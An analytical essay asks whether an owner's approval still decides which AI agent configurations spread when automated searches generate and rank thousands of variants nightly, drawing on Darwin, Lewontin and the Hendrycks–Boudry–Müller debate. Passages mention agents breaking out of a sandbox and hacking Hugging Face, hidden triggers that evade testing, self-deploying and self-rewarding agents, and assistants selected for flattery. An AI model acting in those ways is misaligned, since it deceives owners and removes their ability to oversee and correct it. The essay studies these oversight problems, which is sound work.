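# Whether owner approval still decides which AI agents are copied

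## What it means for an owner's approval to decide which agents are copied

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with tools, such as looking up orders, editing files or sending messages. Its owner is the person or organisation that it obeys and that has the right to deploy, copy or retire it. Some agents gain many copies and successors while others drop out of use, so the agents in service come to resemble the ones that spread. If every agent is obedient, meaning that it does what its owner asks and does not resist change or shutdown, then owners seem to decide which kinds of agent spread, much as dog breeders decide which kinds of dog do. Doubters reply that owners let software choose, and that new versions replace old ones so quickly that an owner's approval may no longer make much difference.

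A hypothetical firm uses an AI agent to answer its customers. Every night, its software tests 10,000 variants of the agent, with different instructions, tools and settings, on a set of recorded customer problems. In the morning, a manager reads a summary of the top scorer, tries a few conversations with it and approves it, as the manager does with 95% of the variants offered. The new agent then handles every customer until another replaces it. The manager could have refused it but never saw the other 9,999 variants, so it is unclear whether the manager or the software selected the agent.

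The firm is invented, but software of this kind exists. *HarnessFlow* (2026) describes a program that starts from one version of the code around a model. It repeatedly picks an earlier version to revise, guided by past scores and records of past runs, and after a fixed number of attempts it keeps the version with the highest score. The search in *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) is more like breeding. A second agent inspects what went wrong, edits the first agent's instructions or tools, and adds the result to the pool if it beats earlier candidates. *HARBOR* (Sengupta and Wang, 2026) applies automated search to the settings of a production coding agent. A delegated search is software that generates and tests versions on an owner's behalf and keeps or discards them, and its score is the measure it uses to rank them.

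### What a copy contains

A firm that copies an agent copies both a model and a harness. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses the formula "Agent = Model + Harness", where the harness is all the code and configuration outside the model. This includes the prompts and tools, the logic that hands work from one agent to another, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. In *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2026) write an agent as a pair (m, h) and count it as changed when either the model m or the harness h changes. Selection can therefore continue for a long time without any change to the model. In *HarnessFlow*, the model stays fixed throughout.

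Commercial platforms treat agents in much the same way. *Define your agent*, a page in the AI company Anthropic's documentation, describes an agent as a reusable, versioned bundle of model, system prompt (the standing instructions), tools and skills. Version numbers start at 1 and increase whenever an update changes something, and the owner can view the full history. Archiving an agent stops new sessions from using it but lets existing sessions continue. Old versions can also stay in use through other agents, because an agent that delegates work to another keeps using the version on its list until someone updates the list.

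Memory is a less clear case, because Anthropic's list of fields has no entry for it, while Zong and colleagues count it as part of the harness. If a firm carries an agent's stored notes over to the next version, it also passes on whatever the agent picked up in use. Here, "configuration" means everything that passes to the copy: model, instructions, tools, stored memory and settings. A lineage is a line of configurations, each derived from an earlier one. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of most of these parts, including memory states, on the grounds that variants that persist and change can be subject to selection.

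### Selection without a named selector

The usual statement of what selection requires comes from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gives three conditions:

- Variation: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
- Differences in success: different variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
- Heredity: parents and offspring are correlated in how much each contributes to later generations.

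Where all three hold, the population evolves. The customer-service agents meet them easily. The 10,000 configurations differ, and one goes into service while the rest go nowhere. If the next night's search starts from the winner, its variants will tend to share whatever made the winner score well, which is the correlation that the third condition asks for. (If the software began from a blank page each night, the case for heredity would be weaker.)

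Lewontin points out that these three conditions leave much open. Inheritance can be genetic or cultural. The second condition doesn't specify why some variants do better, and it doesn't require a struggle. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. Nobody picks the faster strain, but the same three conditions also hold when a breeder picks puppies by hand or a program sorts by score.

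Showing that AI agents undergo selection is fairly easy, but it doesn't establish who is selecting them. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies the conditions for selection to AI agents and declines to separate artificial from natural selection, because people under competitive pressure have little real choice "despite the nominal power formally assigned to them". The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, agree that the conditions hold whether or not people set the criteria. But they think this difference matters a great deal for predicting which traits will result, and they compare AI under human control to domesticated animals.

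### Why it matters who selects

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI rebelling. They say institutions serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need human work and thought to run. As AI replaces that work, that need disappears, and votes and purchases lose force too. This can happen while each AI system does what its operators specified. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an end state in which people keep formal authority but have lost effective influence.

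*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects to gradual scenarios like this forecast, which it says assume uninterrupted technological progress. A manager who approves customer-service agents with little scrutiny is also far from the disempowerment of humanity. But the two problems have the same structure, and the manager's is much easier to examine. If owners' approval does decide which agents are copied, obedience keeps the population of agents in line with what owners want, but otherwise it achieves less than it appears to.

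### Binding filters

A filter is any step that passes some configurations on for copying and stops others. The firm has two filters, the software's ranking and the manager's review. A filter is binding if removing or altering it would change which configurations the firm copies. Whether the manager's review is binding therefore depends on what the firm would have copied otherwise, which a signed approval form alone doesn't show.

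The ranking plainly affects which configuration goes into service, since a random draw would almost certainly pick a different one. The effect of the manager's review is harder to judge. Over 200 nights, the manager turns down about ten offers. Without the review, the firm would have deployed the rejected agent on each of those ten nights, while on the other 190 that night's deployment would have been the same.

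Ten refusals may matter more than their number suggests, because each search starts from the agent in service, so a refusal changes which agent all later ones descend from. Whether that change lasts depends on the search. If the software proposes a near twin of the refused agent the next morning and the manager approves it, the refusal has only delayed adoption by about a day. If the search never returns to that branch, a single refusal has changed the lineage of every later agent.

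A review can also be binding when the manager approves nearly every agent. Suppose the manager always refuses agents that offer refunds unasked, so the firm's engineers set the software to discard such agents before the manager sees them. The manager then approves nearly everything that arrives. If the firm abolished the review, the engineers would eventually stop discarding those agents, and some would go into service. A review can also be binding without reflecting anything the manager wants. If a manager skims the summary and refuses one agent in twenty more or less at random, the review still meets the definition, because different agents would go into service without it.

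### Measuring the choice in bits

Information theory gives a rough measure of how much of the selection happens at each filter. A filter that lets through a fraction p of the agents that reach it supplies −log₂(p) bits. Letting through half of them supplies one bit, letting through a quarter supplies two, and the bits from successive filters add up.

Picking 1 configuration out of 10,000 takes log₂(10,000) = 13.3 bits of information, and the software supplies all of them before the manager arrives. If the manager approves 95% of offers, an approval supplies −log₂(0.95) = 0.07 bits, about half a percent of that amount. A refusal supplies more, −log₂(0.05) = 4.3 bits, because it is rarer. Averaged over approvals and refusals, the manager's decision supplies 0.29 bits a night.

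The manager's share depends heavily on what the software offers. Suppose it sent up a shortlist and the manager had to choose one:

| What the manager receives | Bits from the software | Bits from the manager |
|---|---|---|
| One offer, approved 95% of the time | 13.3 | 0.07 |
| A shortlist of 4 | 11.3 | 2 |
| A shortlist of 100 | 6.6 | 6.6 |

The manager would have to compare a hundred agents every morning to do as much of the choosing as the software. Even a very strict manager who answered yes or no to one offer at a time, and refused half of them, would supply only 1 bit with each approval. The bit count also leaves out the advantage that whoever composes the offer has over someone who can only accept or refuse it.

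The figure of 10,000 is high, since testing agents is expensive and real searches have limited budgets. But the conclusion holds even with 100 candidates, where the software supplies 6.6 bits, about ninety times what an approval adds. The calculation also leaves out how the 10,000 configurations were selected from all the instructions anyone could have written. The software did much of that selection, but the firm may already have fixed the model and ruled out certain tools.

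The more serious limit is that the manager may have written the score. *HarnessFlow* defines the score of a harness h as

$$s(h \mid D) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,r(\mathrm{Agent}(m,h,x),\,y)\,]$$

Here D is a collection of tasks, x is one task, y is what the result is checked against, and r is the rule that turns the check into a number. The score is the average of those numbers. The software does the sorting, but whoever chose D and r decided what counts as best. Suppose the manager once had to choose between two scores, problems solved without a second call and cost per conversation. That one-bit decision may change which of the 10,000 configurations ranks first every night afterwards. Counting bits shows where the selection happens but not whose purpose it serves, so a manager could still get exactly the agents they hoped for when the count is 13.3 against 0.07.

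It is equally compatible with a score that came with the software and that nobody at the firm has thought about since.

### Two tests

Because the place of the choosing and its purpose can come apart, a claim that owners select their agents needs two separate checks.

The removal test checks whether the outcome would change if the owner stopped reviewing. It applies the definition of a binding filter to the owner's own approval. The result can depend on how long the reviews stop. One missed morning shows only whether the manager would have refused that day's offer, while a permanent end to reviews also reveals whatever the engineers had been doing to avoid refusals.

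The changed-wish test is whether different agents would spread if the owner had a different aim but the software, rivals and customers stayed the same. The new aim can take effect through the review, a rewritten score or an instruction to the engineers; any of these counts.

A firm can fail the removal test and pass the changed-wish test. Suppose its manager approves every agent, but rewrote the score last month and got a different sort of agent within days. That manager still seems to select agents, though indirectly. A firm whose manager refuses agents at random passes the removal test but fails the changed-wish test, because removing the review would change what the firm copies and a change in the manager's wishes would not. Approval is a formality when neither change would affect what the firm copies.

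The changed-wish test is the harder of the two to pass. One reason, which Hendrycks gives, is that an owner may be free to write any score, but only one may keep the firm in business. A manager who would prefer slower, more patient agents then ends up with the same agents as a manager who wouldn't. Another reason is turnover, the number of generations a lineage passes through in a given time, such as between two reviews. When turnover is high, a new wish may affect the lineage only after many generations have been copied under the old score.

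Owner approval can also decide some of an agent's traits and not others. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because people can evaluate complex systems only by their behaviour, which limits how well they can test for rare catastrophic failures. Suppose some configurations reveal a customer's address once in a million conversations, and the nightly trial runs a few thousand. A manager who cares intensely about privacy and one who doesn't care at all will approve the same agent. But if they disagree about politeness, which shows up in every conversation, they may well approve different agents.

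Firms could run the removal test on purpose by dropping the review for some of their agents and comparing them with the rest. Evidence on the changed-wish test is harder to get, because it has to come from owners who changed their minds or from owners with different aims who used the same kind of search.

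## The argument that owners do the selecting

Dog breeders with different aims have produced very different dogs. Many wanted meek, obedient animals, so they killed aggressive ones or kept them from breeding. Others bred dogs for fighting. Boudry and Friederich conclude that under domestication everything depends on what the breeders desire, so by their account dog breeders pass the changed-wish test. They think people are domesticating AI in the same sense, and that Hendrycks is therefore wrong to expect AI agents to turn out like wild animals.

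### Darwin's three kinds of selection

Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) discusses selection by breeders before turning to natural selection, in which nobody chooses. In methodical selection, a breeder has "a distinct object in view", such as a strain superior to any in the country, and chooses parents to get it. Unconscious selection needs no such plan and, as Darwin describes it, results from everyone trying to own and breed from the best individual animals. A shepherd who always keeps pups from the best working dog changes the breed over generations, even without intending to.

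All three meet Lewontin's conditions, but their results differ. Darwin wrote that man selects "only for his own good", whereas nature selects for the good of the creature.

The manager at the hypothetical customer-service firm is closer to the shepherd than to the methodical breeder, because the manager wants a good agent now and has no plan for next year's. On Darwin's scheme, someone without such a plan can still be the selector. Unlike the manager, though, the shepherd has the advantage of having watched the dog work.

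Biologists most often define domestication as human control over which animals breed, and Boudry and Friederich adopt that criterion. Animals that escape this control go feral. Domestication comes in degrees, and house cats are only partly domesticated because most of them choose their own mates. Spengler and Oliveira (2026) defend a broader definition. In *Response to: Towards a universal definition of 'domestication'*, they largely accept a critic's remark that it removes the line between domesticated species and those that merely live alongside people. Under that definition, an AI system could be domesticated no matter who chose its successors.

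Controlling the reproduction of AI means deciding which systems to develop, approve and release. Boudry and Friederich point out that GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. Developers may run an evolutionary search in the laboratory, but people still decide whether to launch, change or abandon the results. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control copying, from ecosystem scenarios, in which they do neither. Domestication does not make a system safe, since an army that bred AI for lethality would also have domesticated it.

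### Two meanings of natural selection

Hendrycks starts from two premises, that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. "Selfish" here means spreading one's own information, often at others' expense, with or without intent. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a less scrupulous rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes do better, and other companies will copy it. People check the agents' work carefully at first, then stop after months without having to correct it.

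Boudry and Friederich's objection is that "natural selection" changes meaning along the way. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Any population that meets Lewontin's conditions undergoes natural selection.
2. AI agents meet those conditions.
3. Natural selection tends to produce selfishness.
4. So AI agents will tend to become selfish.

The first step uses the minimal definition, which covers dog breeding as well as selection in the wild. The third step is plausible only for blind selection, in which no intelligent agent sets the criteria. Hendrycks's biological examples involve blind selection. Lions kill other males' cubs, and cuckoos trick other birds into raising their chicks. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions as fully as lions do, yet many breeds became less aggressive. To reach the conclusion, Hendrycks would have to show that selection among AI agents is blind, which doesn't follow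 from the three conditions.

Boudry and Friederich use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith to treat this as a matter of degree. The framework places populations in a "Darwinian space" according to how closely they resemble the standard biological cases. AI development is some distance from those cases because companies borrow from one another, which mixes the lines of descent, and because engineers redesign systems from scratch, whereas biological evolution mostly takes small steps. Boudry and Friederich put the most weight on another dimension, direction by intelligent agents. People can direct both which variants arise and which survive. The second matters more, because an intelligent selector decides what the variants are selected for even if they arise at random.

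Hendrycks can appeal to competitive pressure. If choosing an agent to beat a rival counts as natural selection, then "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". This answers the charge of equivocation only if competition leaves owners very little choice about which agents to copy. How much choice it leaves is an empirical question, and dog breeding doesn't settle it, because breeders rarely go bankrupt over the traits they prefer.

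Boudry and Friederich instead compare AI with other risky technologies. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers care about safety and partly because of regulation and better engineering. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements helped to bankrupt it. Nuclear power also became safer, despite predictions that competition would lower its safety standards. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate, because it has many more uses and engineers understand less about how it works.

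These cases are decent evidence that competition can reward what people want, but weaker evidence that it rewards what *owners* want. An airline owner indifferent to safety would still have had to buy safe aircraft, because passengers and regulators wanted them. Boudry and Friederich are defending selection by humans against blind selection, so which humans do the selecting hardly matters to their argument, but it matters a good deal to the claim that an owner's approval decides which agents spread.

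### Why "selfish" explains little when someone is choosing

Biologists sometimes describe genes as selfish. This is a metaphor, since genes have no desires, but it can be useful to ask which gene gains copies from a trait, especially when the trait does nothing for the animal that carries it. One could use the same metaphor to say that a cocker spaniel's genes manipulate people into breeding more spaniels by making the dogs cute.

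Boudry and Friederich don't think it is strictly false to say that a dog's genes scheme to get copied, but they think it adds nothing once we know that people like floppy ears and breed dogs that have them. Talk of selfish replicators is useful mainly where no intentional agent is doing the selecting. The metaphor also fits every lineage that gains copies, tame or wild, so it gives us no reason to expect a lineage to be selfish in the ordinary sense.

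The same goes for an AI agent that spreads because customers find it charming. We can say that the configuration exploits the customers, or that the firm deployed it because charm brings in sales. The second description is more informative because it shows what to change if we want a different agent. It is no longer the better description when nobody at the firm knows that charm raised the score.

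### Benchmarks, many breeders and chess

Boudry extended the argument in 2026, after Müller, Steels and Szathmáry objected that the comparison with domestic animals is falsely reassuring. In a letter to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but disputed their "assessment of how close we are to a dangerous Darwinian regime" (quoted in their reply). Boudry's essays contain the fuller case.

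One of their examples was the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program in which coding agents rewrite their own code. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that humans still determine which agents continue and which the program discards, because people set the benchmarks. An agent's results on two sets of programming problems largely decide whether it gets to produce offspring. Boudry seems right about where the score comes from, but the owner who runs a search may not have written the benchmark it uses. An owner who uses an existing test has chosen that test, possibly without knowing what else it rewards.

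Müller and colleagues think that when anyone can copy and modify a model, the result looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry answers that most domestication was also decentralised. Thousands of people, many of them with no plan, produced medieval crop varieties and dog breeds. Owners with different tastes bred different kinds of dogs, so a diversity of owners should make it less likely that all AI converges on one selfish type. Some owners will want agents that hook users or attack computers, but Boudry compares these owners to tobacco companies that design cigarettes to be addictive, because in both cases the harm comes from what people want.

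I would expect the diversity to help only where owners differ in what they actually select.

A thousand firms that rank candidates on the same benchmark, or that all need the lowest cost per conversation, will act much like a single breeder. If competition makes them score candidates alike, Hendrycks's objection applies again.

Müller and colleagues say that people bred animals for traits such as milk or fur, which leave human control intact, but will select AI for the cognitive ability on which control depends. Boudry replies that programmers have spent decades selecting chess programs for greater ability. The programs now far outplay every grandmaster and are no harder to control. Boudry adds in an essay for Human Progress, *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, that no chess engine resists a reboot just before checkmate, because its goal applies only within the game.

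Chess programs show that ability can grow enormously without any resistance appearing, but chess is about the easiest case for a breeder. The owner wants wins, wins are simple to count, and the program can act only on a board. Agents that run code and use the internet have far more ways to go wrong. A reader of Boudry's later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, objected that agents running on OpenAI's models had broken out of a sandbox and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Even if Boudry is right that capable agents can stay obedient, it would still be open whether owners decide which agents are copied.

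That later essay recommends *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* by the engineer Eric Drexler, who reached a similar position independently. Drexler (2025) starts from the principle that "what selects determines what survives". Wild animals had to keep themselves alive to leave descendants. AI developers select parameters, model designs and training procedures for how well the resulting system performs, not for its own survival. Drexler therefore finds AI development closer to animal breeding than to evolution in the wild.

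Drexler is less reassured by this than Boudry. People who select systems for pleasing them may get systems that are extremely good at it, at the expense of their own judgement and abilities. Social media algorithms already do harm by succeeding on measures that people chose. People may therefore have full control over selection and still come to regret the systems they selected.

### When the comparison with breeders holds

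An owner is the breeder only if they control copying and can observe the traits that matter.

A manager who wrote the score, understands what it measures and can rewrite it still decides which agents are copied, even if the score does all the sorting. The manager is like a cattle breeder who weighs every calf and breeds only from the heaviest tenth. By the bit count, the scale supplies all 3.3 bits of selection, but the breeder is still the one selecting. The breeder decided to weigh the calves, can overrule the reading for a lame one, and can switch to measuring milk next year.

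By Boudry and Friederich's own criterion, what matters is who actually makes the reproductive decisions. A house cat's owner has every right to keep it indoors and decide which cats it meets, but most owners don't, so the cats choose their mates. An owner whose software automatically puts each night's winner into service also keeps the right to step in. But if the owner never uses that right, the agents are about as domesticated as the cats, unless the owner's wishes shape decisions about copying through the score.

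The limits of observation are a harder problem for this argument. Müller and colleagues argue that people can judge complex AI only by its behaviour. Boudry replies that breeders have always worked this way, picking dogs by looks and conduct for millennia while knowing nothing of genetics. But Boudry and Friederich had already conceded that such breeding can go wrong. Crops sometimes became poisonous when a dormant gene reactivated, as often happened with potatoes. Boudry and Friederich are right that this isn't blind selection for selfishness, but the growers didn't select the poison either; they chose the potatoes they wanted and got a trait they had not been checking for. The same thing happens in domestication generally. According to *Getting Back to Nature*, domestication changes organisms through the unintended effects of propagation as well as through deliberate selection.

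An agent might also hide a trait from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich answer that an agent with selfish motives to hide is already selfish, and the evolutionary argument was supposed to explain that selfishness. Obedient agents have no such motives, but their owners can still miss a trait that no agent is hiding, because the tests never bring it out.

### Owners with truthful assistants

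AI might help owners see what they are missing. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, the researcher Tom Davidson challenges Kulveit and colleagues' forecast by asking how the few dozen people who run the dominant countries and leading AI companies could lose control if their AI is aligned. He argues that truthful, superintelligent assistants would tell them that their present course leads to catastrophe, and that they should be able to agree to change course because they are few and deal with one another repeatedly. Davidson expects power to concentrate in a few hands. He guesses that this outcome and a catastrophe from misaligned AI are each ten times more likely than everyone being disempowered even though alignment is solved.

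An assistant could help the customer-service manager in the same way. It could read the test conversations of all 10,000 variants and report that the recent winners score well partly by ending difficult conversations early. After that one warning, the manager could change how variants are scored, and might gain more control than from years of morning reviews.

An AI assistant's advice would help only if the manager could bear the consequences of acting on it and had picked a truthful assistant. The second condition often fails in the most persuasive version of gradual disempowerment that Davidson can construct. In that version, about twenty companies develop frontier AI and hundreds more adapt it for sale. Most people come to prefer assistants that play down the risks. Some people still want truthful assistants, and some companies supply them, but other people deny that these assistants are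 more truthful. They treat warnings from people who use the truthful assistants as attacks on their own status, and they ignore rigorous studies showing that their own assistants are worse guides to the truth.

A market in which owners choose flattering assistants is close to Drexler's worry about systems that people select for being pleasing. The owners do the selecting in such a market. They pass the changed-wish test, because they would get candid assistants if they wanted candour. But by choosing flattering assistants now, they lose the information they would need to choose well later.

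### Foresight that is not the owner's

Boudry and Friederich leave a gap when they discuss AI that improves itself. They say that blind evolution would not necessarily follow if such systems escaped human control. Capable agents could plan their own development, deciding which features to build, keep or weed out, and Boudry and Friederich see no reason to think this would be any blinder than selection by human breeders. That is a reasonable answer to Hendrycks, but it separates the question of whether anyone with foresight is selecting from the question of whether the owner is. Boudry and Friederich could treat these as one question in their dog-breeding example.

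They have in mind very advanced systems that have slipped out of human control, but the same separation can occur with an agent that never disobeys. Suppose the manager tells an agent to improve the customer-service agent but gives it no score, so it has to decide what counts as better. It reads old complaints, concludes that customers value speed over thoroughness, writes a test that rewards speed, and keeps the variants that pass. It can explain every step, and it would stop if the manager asked. The agent selects variants deliberately, but the manager never chose speed as the criterion.

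Whether the manager is still the selector depends on why the agent chose speed as its criterion. If the agent worked out what the manager would want, and would have written a different test for a manager who valued patience, it is like a hired kennel hand who knows the employer's taste in dogs. The manager's wishes still guide the selection, even though the agent does the work. If the agent would have chosen speed for any manager, because of its training or because speed is easy to measure, the manager's wishes don't affect that trait unless the manager notices and objects.

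In many cases the manager will have no view about speed and thoroughness until someone asks. Until then, even an obedient agent has no wish of the manager's to follow, so it uses its own judgement. Such a case fits neither of Müller and colleagues' categories. The manager still controls copying, which rules out an ecosystem scenario, but a breeder scenario requires a person to set the selection criterion, and no person did.

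## The argument that delegation and turnover take selection away from owners

People who doubt that owners do the selecting argue that the manager at the customer-service firm approves agents without having compared them with the alternatives, and that agents change so often between careful reviews that small changes can add up to a large one nobody approved. They can still accept that no agent has ever gone into service without approval, that every agent obeys, that the search software does exactly what the firm set it to do, and that the manager could shut everything down tomorrow.

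### Approving without comparing

A firm that runs AI agents must decide which configuration to deploy, how many copies to run and when to retire old versions. It can delegate all three decisions to software. An automated search can choose a new configuration each night, and a routing program can send more customers to whichever version closes the most cases. A version that stops receiving customers is in effect retired, even though nobody at the firm decided to retire it.

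Each of these steps is reasonable, since no manager could test 10,000 variants by hand. But the manager now judges only that an agent is good enough, not that it is better than the alternatives, as a breeder does when picking one puppy from a litter. If 500 of the 10,000 variants would have been good enough, the score determines which of those 500 is chosen. They may differ in how quickly they offer refunds or how readily they pass a customer to a human, and the manager's approval doesn't affect which of these traits are selected. This is true even if the agents are obedient, because the manager never asked for one of the 500 rather than another.

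In Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry repeats that people still decide which AI systems to release, while conceding that some systems improve themselves without direct supervision. His claim about release is a fair description of how a large AI company releases a new model, but it fits a nightly change to an agent's instructions less well, because there a person only approves or rejects a single candidate.

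Davidson offers a better defence in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, where he argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could increase people's effective control, since people are often closed-minded and incompetent. A manager who insisted on comparing agents personally might get through 20 of them and end up with one they liked less than the one a delegate would have chosen. Delegation therefore takes selection away from owners only for traits where the score doesn't match the owner's wishes and the owner isn't checking.

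### Moving away from the breeder scenario

Müller and colleagues define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. In an ecosystem scenario, people neither set the selection criteria nor control copying. One of their examples, as Boudry recounts, is Tierra, a program in which digital organisms copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody tells the program which organisms are best, yet parasites evolve, followed by parasites that live off those parasites.

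Two of the recent developments that Müller and colleagues list show how an owner could drift from the breeder scenario towards the ecosystem one. Self-rewarding agents score their own work, which weakens people's hold on the criteria. Self-deploying agents put themselves into service, which weakens people's hold on copying. An owner might ask for both to save time, and an obedient agent would comply. (Agents that escape or copy themselves without permission, which Müller and colleagues also fear, are a separate danger that obedience rules out.)

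Boudry points out that people keep Tierra safely in a sandbox, and thinks an automated search against human-written benchmarks is much closer to plant breeding. But a system can be very different from Tierra and still give its owner little control over particular traits.

### Selection before and after the owner's choice

Müller and colleagues, whom Boudry quotes at length, write that selection acts at several stages of an algorithm's "life history". An AI company may select for docility, but platforms may later select for engagement or the ability to get past filters, and markets may reward an early release over a safe one. Selection at later stages can bring back traits that the first developer bred out.

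In the customer-service case, one company trains the model, another sells a template for building agents on it, and the firm adapts the template through its own search. Customers then use some agents more than others. The firm owns the agent but makes only one of these choices. Boudry replies, as with the tobacco companies, that the people at each stage are still breeding AI for traits they value. This means that people still control selection, though often those people are not the owner.

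Later stages can undo early selection by changing the agents. If the template seller removed every configuration that flatters customers, flattery could not return as long as nobody altered the template. But the firm's search produces 10,000 new variants a night, and some of them will flatter. If flattery raises the score, it will soon return. To prevent that, the template seller would have to influence what the firm rewards, which is much harder than selling it a blunt agent.

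Owners' tastes may change too. Müller and colleagues ask "who was controlling whom" when people bred sugar beet for sugar and cannabis for its active ingredient. Boudry thinks this adds nothing to familiar worries about addiction. In a reply to Davidson's notes, Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that culture largely forms consumers' preferences, which economists usually take as given, and so whoever produces most of the culture gains influence over what people want. Davidson answers that people will own the AI systems that produce the culture and so will still control this influence.

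A small version of this could happen at the firm. After a year of reading cheerful replies, the manager might find a plain one rude and reject an agent that would have seemed fine at the start. The manager would still pass the changed-wish test, because a manager with different tastes would get different agents. But the earlier agents would have helped form the taste the manager now uses to choose new ones.

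### What a reviewer can't see

In the Human Progress essay, Boudry quotes Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". Müller and colleagues make much the same point about AI when they warn that testers will miss rare failures.

If an agent completes a trial of n conversations without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. After a clean trial of 3,000 conversations, the agent could therefore still fail about once in every thousand. To rule out a rate above one in a million, the firm would need about three million clean conversations.

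Müller and colleagues stand by this argument in their July 2026 rejoinder, and Boudry grants that it is "probably true, and not without risk". Boudry adds that engineers once built many things without fully understanding how they worked, and that AI may be returning us to that tradition.

Dog breeders also judged by behaviour, but Boudry's comparison with them leaves out how much more of it they usually saw in each generation. A farmer might know a dog for several years before breeding from it, and could see how its pups turned out before breeding from them. Suppose the firm handles 100,000 conversations a week and its agents reveal a customer's address once in a million conversations. The first leak will come after about ten weeks on average. If the firm replaces its agent nightly, about 70 generations will have inherited the fault by then.

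Müller and colleagues also worry about deception and hidden triggers, inputs that set off behaviour that ordinary safety testing doesn't reveal or remove. Boudry replies that language models produce deceptive text because they continue whatever story they are placed in, and that AI companies retrain models that behave badly. Under competition, models have scored better on alignment tests over time, which Boudry calls domestication working as advertised. An obedient agent wouldn't deceive its owner, but it could have a trigger that neither of them has detected. Companies can use retraining to select against bad behaviour only after somebody has noticed it.

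Checks can even favour hidden faults. Müller and colleagues compare imperfect control of evolving AI to antibiotics, which favour resistant bacteria. They mean systems that reproduce against people's wishes, but the same logic can apply to obedient agents. If the firm's software discards every variant that is rude in the recorded test conversations, it still keeps any that are rude only in situations the recordings don't include. Those variants pass the test without trying to evade it. The effect should be strongest when the search uses the same test for many generations, and a firm can weaken it by collecting new test conversations.

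### Selecting for ability

Müller and colleagues say that animal and plant breeding left human control intact, but that the selection of AI for cognitive capacity may erode it. They make this comparison in a figure reproduced in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research release about the PNAS paper.

The first half of this contrast is too simple, because breeders also selected for traits that affect control, above all tameness. The same release says that thousands of years of breeding made domesticated animals *more* controllable. Owners of AI could likewise select for ability and controllability together. It is less clear what happens when the two conflict. The July rejoinder says that a trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes the risk worse, and even obedient agents can face that trade-off.

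One of the firm's configurations might ask a human before giving any refund over £50, while another asks only above £500. Both obey the firm's rules and would stop if told to. The second closes cases faster, so it scores higher if speed is rewarded, and the next search starts from that configuration. Over time the agents ask for permission less often, so people at the firm keep the right to refuse a refund but have fewer occasions to use it.

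An agent's ability can also make its owner's approval less informative. The owners of Boudry's chess programs don't need to understand the moves, because anyone can read the result of a game. But when a legal agent negotiates a settlement, judging whether the client could have got better terms takes much of the skill needed to negotiate them. Once the agent is more skilled at negotiating than its owner, the owner can still approve or refuse, but has to rely on other evidence, such as the outcomes of similar cases or another AI system's assessment.

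### Many generations between reviews

A breeder who mates dogs at two years old gets through about 20 generations in a 40-year career, while a search that replaces its agent every night gets through 20 in less than three weeks. AI lineages can also change more from one generation to the next. Dogs can't pass on what they learn, but according to the HUN-REN release, evolvable AI could inherit what earlier versions acquired in use and could improve by design without waiting for a useful mutation.

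The manager compares each new agent with yesterday's. If each one ends conversations two seconds sooner than the last, no single comparison will reveal much, but after 200 approvals conversations will be more than six minutes shorter. The manager might have refused the 200th agent outright on the first day, so approving every step is not the same as approving the total change. The manager's sense of what is normal may also have shifted along with the agents.

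Some changes happen without a review. Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills, memory and helper agents during a continuous run. It can also combine these revisions with updates to the underlying model without restarting the run. An owner who reviews agents only before deployment might never see the configuration the agent has by the end of the run.

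Rana and Singh want regulators to ask "Can this system become a lineage?", and they propose checking for five properties:

- It can create copies or new instances autonomously.
- Prompts, memories, tools, code or policies persist from one version to the next.
- It has some means of variation, such as rewriting or fine-tuning.
- Something selects among the variants, such as a benchmark, user engagement or the market.
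- It can act on its surroundings, for instance through a browser, cloud resources or an organisation's workflows.

The customer-service system arguably has all five, even though each agent obeys and a human approves every deployment. So the list is a good way to find lineages that need watching, but it can't establish who is directing them.

High turnover can also help the owner, because it speeds up whatever the selection favours, including what the owner wants. If the manager rewrites the score tonight, a different sort of agent can be in service tomorrow, whereas a dog breeder who changes their mind may wait years to see much difference. Turnover becomes a problem when the score is slightly wrong, or when traits it ignores drift, and the lineage changes a lot before anyone reviews it. The number of generations between serious reviews therefore matters more than the number of generations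 per year.

Davidson argues more generally that if disempowerment is gradual, people could watch it happen, understand it better and respond as problems appeared, perhaps with AI's help. This is reassuring if gradual change also takes a long time, but a lineage that produces a new generation every night can go through hundreds of small changes between two annual reviews.

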